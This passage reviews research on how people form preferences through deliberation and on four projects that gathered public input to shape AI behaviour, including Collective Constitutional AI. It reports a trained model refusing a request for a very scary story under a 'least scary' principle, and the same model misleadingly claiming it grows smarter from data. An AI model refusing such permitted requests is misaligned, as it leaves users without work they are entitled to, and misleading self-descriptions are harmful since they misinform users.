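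Experts are a strange standard for taste, since a student who prefers cheap jam isn't wrong. A later experiment, *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson and colleagues, 1993), used a better standard, which was how satisfied students were with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. A developer should take this seriously, because people will have to live with the rules they recommend. But preferences for jam and posters are matters of feeling, much like the preferences for ice cream that Taylor's account of articulation leaves aside. The students' reasons also went unquestioned, much like those of the people in the written reflection group.

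In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested the moral opinions of 160 people in Sweden, who spoke to somebody as part of the experiment. Participants rated how far they agreed with twelve moral statements on a questionnaire attached to a clipboard. When they turned the page, a strip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed another strip underneath. Two statements now had the opposite meaning, but the participants' ratings were unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

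The researchers then asked participants to read some statements aloud and explain their answers. In all, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a good public defence as a sign that a person has settled what she wants. These people defended a position to another person minutes after saying the opposite, so their fluency showed only that they could think of reasons. This doesn't mean they had no views. Many participants noticed at least one of the reversals, and a survey on a clipboard is easier to tamper with than an opinion that somebody has already argued for in a group.

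In a follow-up study, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues again reversed some of the participants' answers without telling them. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. Both groups' real opinions shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments.

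Of the experiments described here, this one gives the strongest support to the claim that people create preferences by articulating them. It is also the best reason not to rely on that claim when choosing a value target. Explaining a position made people hold it more firmly, even though they had been tricked into it. So if a forum's participants still hold their new views six months later, that is only weak evidence that the views are good.

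### Like-minded groups

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with similar politics. The groups from Boulder were liberal and those from Colorado Springs were conservative. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Members of the same group agreed with one another more, and the views of the two cities were further apart.

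This is group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further after talking. The participants recorded their views privately before and after the discussion, so they weren't just keeping quiet about their doubts. Deliberative polls use private questionnaires to protect people from pressure, but these would not have prevented the polarisation.

Sunstein argues that groups polarise because people want the group to think well of them and because they hear a one-sided selection of arguments. The second reason is enough on its own. Suppose there are six good arguments for approval prompts and six against, and every supporter of prompts knows three arguments for them and one against, a lead of two. Between them, six supporters might know all six arguments for prompts but only two against, so each would leave the discussion with a lead of four, without anyone having lied or given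 in to pressure. If three supporters met three equally well-informed opponents instead, the group could hear all twelve arguments, and the lead would disappear.

Landemore and Mercier reply that this isn't deliberation. By their definition, people deliberate only when they exchange arguments for and against something, and like-minded people who add to each other's arguments are merely having a discussion. Defenders of deliberation could misuse this definition by claiming, whenever a group turned out badly, that it hadn't deliberated. But anyone with a transcript can check whether the group considered both sides without knowing where it ended up. Landemore and Mercier also think that a group of like-minded people can avoid polarising if someone plays devil's advocate.

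An organiser can easily end up with a lopsided group, as happened with one of the Scottish juries. In Helensburgh, where a wind farm was under consideration, most of the recruits who failed to turn up were moderate supporters of wind power. The 14 people who came started out close to neutral on energy policy, averaging +0.43, and finished at −8.21 on a scale that goes down to −12, after hearing witnesses on both sides. The one juror who consistently favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one" throughout. Thompson and colleagues found that not everybody became more extreme, and some jurors became more supportive during the process. Still, a developer who had run only this jury would have arrived at a very different rule from one who had run the jury in Aberfeldy, which stayed favourable to wind power.

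Mixed groups and moderators reduce the danger of polarisation. Thompson and colleagues cite research by Strandberg and Berg in which groups with a facilitator did not polarise. The broadest evidence comes from deliberative polls, which combine moderators with random assignment to groups. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 polls. They found no regular or strong tendency to polarise, and if anything a faint movement towards the middle. Fishkin invented the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but with so many groups the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

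Random assignment will leave some groups without an opponent, though, if few people hold the opposing view. If 10% of participants object to approval prompts, about 28% of groups of twelve will have no objectors (0.9¹² = 0.28). Organisers could place at least one objector in every group, but each might be as isolated as the juror in Helensburgh. It may be better to put two or three objectors in half the groups and none in the rest, then compare the results.

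### Who does the talking

Even in a well-mixed group, members hear only the views of those who speak. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) recorded 94 groups of five as they chose a principle for distributing income. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke less than their share and other members saw them as having less authority. The gap disappeared when women were few but the group had to decide unanimously, and when there were many women and the group decided by majority vote.

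So a person's silence may depend on who is in her group and how the group decides. If people work out what they want by stating it, those who speak less benefit less from the forum. If listening is enough, they lose little, but the rest of the group doesn't hear their arguments. In the clinic example, a carer who books appointments for several relatives might know why a prompt every time wouldn't work, but say nothing because two confident men have spent the session talking about fraud.

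Deliberative polls don't ask groups to reach a joint decision, which should reduce the pressure on minorities. In the Meta forums, the moderating software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had said nothing. Luskin and colleagues looked at whether groups moved towards the opinions of their socially advantaged members, such as men and people with more education. They found no regular pattern, and a slight movement away from those opinions.

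That is reassuring about the averages, but it doesn't show that everybody spoke, or that the people who said little had nothing to add. Most participants in the forum on AI glasses thought everyone had a chance to take part, but people who have grown used to saying little may think an ordinary discussion was fair. Software that controls the speaking queue can also time the speakers. Organisers could publish each person's share of the speaking time with the results, and check whether groups in which two people did most of the talking chose different rules from the rest.

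## From people's answers to an AI system's behaviour

A survey or forum gives a developer percentages, statements and reasons. Someone then has to combine them, turn them into rules or training data, and check how the resulting system behaves. Four projects between 2023 and 2025 carried out at least some of these steps.

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The process builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares possible responses against written principles, and developers use its choices as training data.

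In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) considered principles chosen in this way too vague. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about the values behind their answers. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked the public what a chatbot should achieve and left experts to work out how. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the public's rankings of chatbot responses with the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave.

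| Project | Participants | How the answers were combined | What came out | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Support multiplied across opinion groups | 75 principles and a model trained on them | Separate raters, standard benchmarks |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 US adults | Judgements of which value is wiser | A map of 85 values, no trained model | The participants, who judged the map |
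| Chain of Alignment | About 600 US adults and 7 experts | Support in the least favourable group | Objectives, and rules for scoring responses, no trained model | Mental health experts |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Shared preferences, then internal review | Changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI's researchers and reviewers, with AI models |

### Votes, interviews and rankings

In the Anthropic project, participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They saw many of each other's views but not the reasons behind them, and they could not reply to each other. Huang and colleagues accept that discussion might have produced a more reflective result.

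The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but only after a screening question had removed most people with little interest in AI. Participants had to have talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The organisers added this requirement because unscreened participants in pilot runs had submitted useless statements more often. The constitution therefore represents Americans who were already following AI.

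Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants to explain their values in much more detail. Their idea of a value came from Charles Taylor's work on the things people regard as worthier than others. Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl asking what to do about an abortion, and told a chatbot what the reply should take into account. If somebody answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a decision in their own life and what they had paid attention to when they made it. It then wrote a "values card" listing those things. In the clinic example, a woman who says that software should never spend her money might get a card about having the chance to spot a mistake before it costs her anything.

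Other participants then read short stories, written by GPT-4, about somebody who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by writing an equally convincing story about the opposite change and seeing how many people agree with that one too.

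Konya and colleagues had a different concern, that people's preferences between replies can mix what they want with guesses about what works. Someone who prefers one reply to a person in a mental health crisis may want the person to survive and be guessing which reply will help. It is up to her to say what she wants, but her guess may be wrong. The researchers therefore asked the public only for good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that the chatbot should respect while pursuing those outcomes. Someone who wants approval prompts to prevent fraud would ask for less fraud, and security experts would decide whether prompts achieve it. If she also wants to be asked for its own sake, she could list that under values.

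OpenAI's participants worked separately and on more concrete material. They ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good response. None of the four projects had members of the public argue with each other in small groups, as participants in deliberative polls do.

### Three rules, three winners

Suppose 1,000 people vote on statements about the clinic agent, and they fall into a group of 800 and a group of 200 with different outlooks.

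| Statement | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Overall support | Group support multiplied | Lowest group support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: ask before paying more than the user's limit | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Y: pay small fees without asking | 85% | 30% | 74% | 0.26 | 30% |
| Z: report every payment afterwards | 65% | 100% | 72% | 0.65 | 65% |

If the developer has to choose between X and Y, Y has more overall support, by 74% to 70%, but X scores higher when the two groups' support is multiplied, by 0.49 to about 0.26. When all three statements are considered, the same answers produce a different winner under each rule. Y has the highest overall support, Z has the highest product, and X has the highest support from whichever group supports it less.

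Huang and colleagues multiplied. For each statement they calculated

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

The score is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Raising support for X by ten points has the same effect on the score in either group, but it takes 80 people in the large group and only 20 in the small one, so each member of the small group has four times as much influence. Scoring by overall support would give everyone equal influence, but the 800 could then impose a rule that most of the 200 reject.

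*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the Anthropic project still involved a kind of majority rule, but the project required more than a simple majority. There were two opinion groups, and a statement's score was its support in one group multiplied by its support in the other. A statement needed a score of 0.723 to get into the constitution. Since no group's support can exceed 100%, this required at least 72.3% support in both groups. X, Y and Z would all have failed. A statement with 85% support in each group would also have narrowly failed, with a score of 0.7225.

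The objection is stronger for people who don't form a group. An algorithm found the two groups by looking for people who voted alike. A statement could enter the public constitution even if 14% of each group disliked it, and those people might all be deaf, or all be carers. Huang and colleagues set the threshold for including statements themselves, rather than democratically, so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They thought a similar length would make the training more likely to work.

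*Chain of Alignment* used demographic groups, such as age groups, religions and political parties. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the group that supported it least. This rule protects only the groups that were listed.

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages, because they rejected both averages and vote totals. If people judge value A wiser than value B, and others judge value D wiser than A, then D also gains from the support for A. They report that the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion rose towards the top of this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. They see this as a sign that the ranking favours expertise, though it is one value in one scenario and may not happen elsewhere. The method also depends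 on the moral view that people whose values others consider wise should have more say than people whose values are merely common.

Deliberation can change people's answers without settling which rule to use. Suppose the 200 hear the arguments and their support for Y doubles to 60%. Multiplying now puts Y just ahead of X, at 0.51 to 0.49, while X still wins under the lowest-group rule. The discussion may have brought the groups closer, but somebody still has to decide how far 200 people can block what most of the 800 want. The participants could vote on that too, but then somebody would have to choose a rule for counting that vote.

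A developer can at least choose the rule based on what is at stake. If Y is only a default, the 140 people in the small group who don't support it can change a setting, so overall support seems good enough. If no user can switch Y off, the developer has a much stronger reason to protect the small group.

### What goes missing when answers become rules

The winning statements still have to be put into a form that the training method can use. Huang and colleagues combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but this rewording changed the requirement. A person who wants a respectful chatbot may be content with ordinary politeness, but the reworded principle always favours the more respectful response.

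One principle in the public constitution is "Choose the response that is least scary." When somebody asked a model trained on this constitution for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a comparison model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote one. The participants who voted for that principle probably wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten people for no reason. They could not add "unless the user asks for it", although many people make this kind of exception when they describe in their own words how a model should behave.

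Another principle favours the response that most indicates learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied, "The more data I'm exposed to, the smarter I become!" That is misleading, because a trained model doesn't get smarter by talking to people. The public constitution also calls for truthfulness several times, but it has no guidance on which principle comes first, and Huang and colleagues say that they left such conflicts to the model to resolve. The researchers wrote the prompts for both examples to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

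An interview gives people more room to state conditions, but those conditions can still be lost. Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce a chatbot's interview with a Christian participant who opposed abortion. The chatbot produced a card stating that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everybody, although the project aimed to build one shared map of values. She repeated her condition, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the card does not include the condition.

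A developer would have good reasons to reject that condition, since ChatGPT serves people of every religion and none. But rejecting it openly is different from counting her as a supporter of a general principle she refused to accept. Overall, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, but somebody who believes her card will apply only to her own conversations may be easier to satisfy.

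Developers also tend to leave out the questions on which people disagree. Participants in the Anthropic project voted on whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The two opinion groups were too far apart on both statements, so the project included neither. This doesn't make the model neutral, because it still has to respond if a user asks whether her town should close a road that a few people depend on. The developer has learned nothing from the public about how it should respond. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise left out the conflicts they could not resolve, about 4% of cases, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared.

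The developer loses both the disagreement and the reasons for it. If some of the 140 people who don't support Y have lost money to fraud, an agent with a refund guarantee might win them over, but the developer can't learn this from their votes. Reading the reasons can add information, as it did when OpenAI tried two ways of turning participants' answers into proposals. One way used an AI model to search for patterns of disagreement between the participants and the Model Spec, and the other had a researcher read through the answers. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every answer if there were many more participants.

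Participants never get to vote on some questions. In the Anthropic project, moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. An agent that can send e-mail could, but a developer who reused the 2023 constitution for such an agent would find no principle on the subject and might wrongly conclude that the public had no view.

Every project also has to apply people's answers to cases that nobody asked about. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this by showing participants cards from all three of their scenarios and asking which would be wise in the scenario they had chosen. People picked cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). This is weaker evidence than it seems that answers carry over to other cases, because a program had already selected the cards closest to each participant's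 own value, which probably filtered out cards that didn't fit.

### Agreement on aims, discretion over means

Around 300 people voted on the final version of the objectives in *Chain of Alignment*, and 96% to 98% supported each set as a whole. Even in the least favourable demographic group, support was between 92% and 96%. Konya and colleagues note that an earlier project of similar design, which asked about policies, reached 76%. They suggest that people agree more readily on aims when they don't have to agree on how to achieve them.

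That is plausible, but the disagreement may only have moved to a stage where the public has no vote. Few people would oppose one of the objectives, that the user takes positive action to make their situation less urgent, but they might well disagree about whether a chatbot should alert a suicidal user's family against her wishes. A mental health expert can estimate how many lives this would save and how many users it would drive away, but that expertise can't determine whether it is worth overriding her wishes.

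The experts didn't all agree either. For each rule and objective, Konya and colleagues took the share of experts who thought the rule would make the objective more likely and subtracted the share who thought it would make it less likely. A score of 1 means every expert expected the rule to help. The average score was 0.35, so the experts often disagreed or expected no effect.

The sample may also have been unusually easy to please. Only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a 2023 survey of Americans by the Pew Research Center. In the early stage, which used a separate sample of about 300, only around ten people voted on each of the more than 1,000 submitted statements, and a program predicted how the others would have voted. The final vote counted people's actual votes, but it covered only the ideas that remained after those predictions, a summary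 by GPT-4 and a revision by experts.

### Did the systems change?

Only the Anthropic project trained a model on the public's answers. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public constitution or Anthropic's, which makes it unusually easy to attribute differences in behaviour to the constitution. About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public version puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid.

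The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The two models scored about the same on language (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Paid raters who chatted with both found them equally helpful. They slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, equivalent to being preferred in about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant.

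These results are evidence against the worry that public input would make a model worse, but they are weaker evidence that the model follows the principles the public chose. A model can score well on a bias test without following any particular principle, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. In February 2025, *C3AI* (2025) still described this as a question researchers had yet to investigate. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the small differences might not recur if they repeated the training.

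Konya and colleagues built a tool for scoring responses, but did not train a new model. A language model scores each response by how well it follows the experts' rules, giving more weight to rules the experts rated as more useful. On 65 responses, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' own judgements. A developer could use such scores in training, or to check a model before release. The correlation measures how well a program can imitate the experts, not whether a distressed user would be better off or whether the public would approve.

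OpenAI had an AI model use the Model Spec to rank the same responses that participants had ranked, and the model's rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of responses, random rankings would match 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements involved political, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI points out that the model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. It might have agreed with participants quite often without the Spec. Repeating the ranking once with no Spec and once with an altered one would show how much of the agreement depends on the Spec.

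OpenAI then adopted some of the proposed changes to the Spec, deferred others and set aside the rest. The model still has to be trained on any change to the Spec, so the report is evidence of what the company intends, but not yet of how ChatGPT behaves.

### Going back to the participants

None of the four projects showed participants how a finished system behaved and asked whether this was what they had meant. Klingefjord and colleagues came closest. They showed each participant where their value had ended up on a map, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair. They also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, whose participants rated that process lower on every question about its legitimacy. But the 89% were approving a position on a map, and a model trained on a map that seems fair can still behave badly.

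Konya and colleagues went back to the public for a second vote after experts had revised the objectives, which is a safeguard against experts rewriting what people wanted. However, the experts wrote the rules after that vote, and no member of the public judged the 65 responses. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants, and that to find out whether it had understood participants, it would need to ask them about each change and its effects on the model.

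Asking participants to judge the resulting models' responses need not be expensive. Huang and colleagues already had two working models, and they paid raters to make 500 comparisons for each pair of models they tested. They could have shown the original participants some of the same responses, without saying which model had written them, and asked which ones fitted the rules they had voted for. Somebody who had supported "least scary" would have seen that the model refused a request for a ghost story, and could have proposed an exception. The test should include ordinary requests as well as striking ones, because a person may approve of a rule in one case and dislike it in many others.

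### Who chooses the questions, and who may ignore the answers

Critics of company-run consultations can point to choices the company makes at both the start and the end of the process. OpenAI selected the prompts and had AI models write the responses, and says this selection shaped the feedback. In the Anthropic project, participants wrote most of the statements, but the organisers began with 21 of their own, seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to have mattered much, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were more likely to see the organisers' statements.

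That is a fair reply to the charge that the organisers steered the votes, but it doesn't address how narrow the question was. People could say how a chatbot should talk, but not whether the company should release it or who should oversee it. Huang and colleagues concede that their method leaves out organisational and governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from them.

Companies can let the public set more of the agenda. An undated speech published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, describes a project with OpenAI in which 1,000 American survey participants set the agenda for an online deliberative forum. This doesn't guarantee that the company will act on the forum's conclusions, but the company no longer decides alone what people may discuss.

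Developers do not have to follow the public's answers. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, changes already under way and practical limits. The company defends this by noting that its study recorded individual preferences on particular prompts, and that participants may not have considered the wider effects on society. For example, a single piece of political writing tailored to one reader may look harmless, but millions of them could amount to a manipulation campaign.

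The risk of mass manipulation is a good reason not to adopt every popular proposal automatically, but a poor reason to stop consulting people. A deliberative forum would put this kind of objection to its participants, and OpenAI could have explained it to the people who ranked the responses and asked them again. If they changed their minds, the company would have public support for its refusal. If they didn't, it would at least know that it was overruling a considered view rather than a first reaction. OpenAI itself says it needs methods with more context and more time for deliberation.

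OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher it sits in the Model Spec's hierarchy, which ranks the company's own rules above the settings that users can adjust. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults and the least over limits that nobody can switch off, even though people have the strongest claim to a say in rules they can't escape. One argument for this arrangement is that a limit that protects wives from a husband's veto over their medical appointments should stay even if most respondents dislike it. But a company can use the same discretion to protect vulnerable people or its sales, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it is doing.

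Developers could make this easier to judge by announcing in advance which decisions are open, how they will combine people's answers and on what grounds they may refuse to follow them, and then explaining each refusal. Participants in the Anthropic project read that their votes would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", but they could not have known that a statement could have 85% support and still fail. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both published their participants' answers, so anyone can apply a different combining rule and see which principles would have won.

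Consultation has continued since these projects, but it has mostly remained advisory. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and wrote that it wanted "much more broad public input" in future. The August report followed from that ambition, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. The industry forum on agents in November 2025 brought in several other companies. The Living Library lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. A company can commission several such projects and decide which to use after seeing the results.
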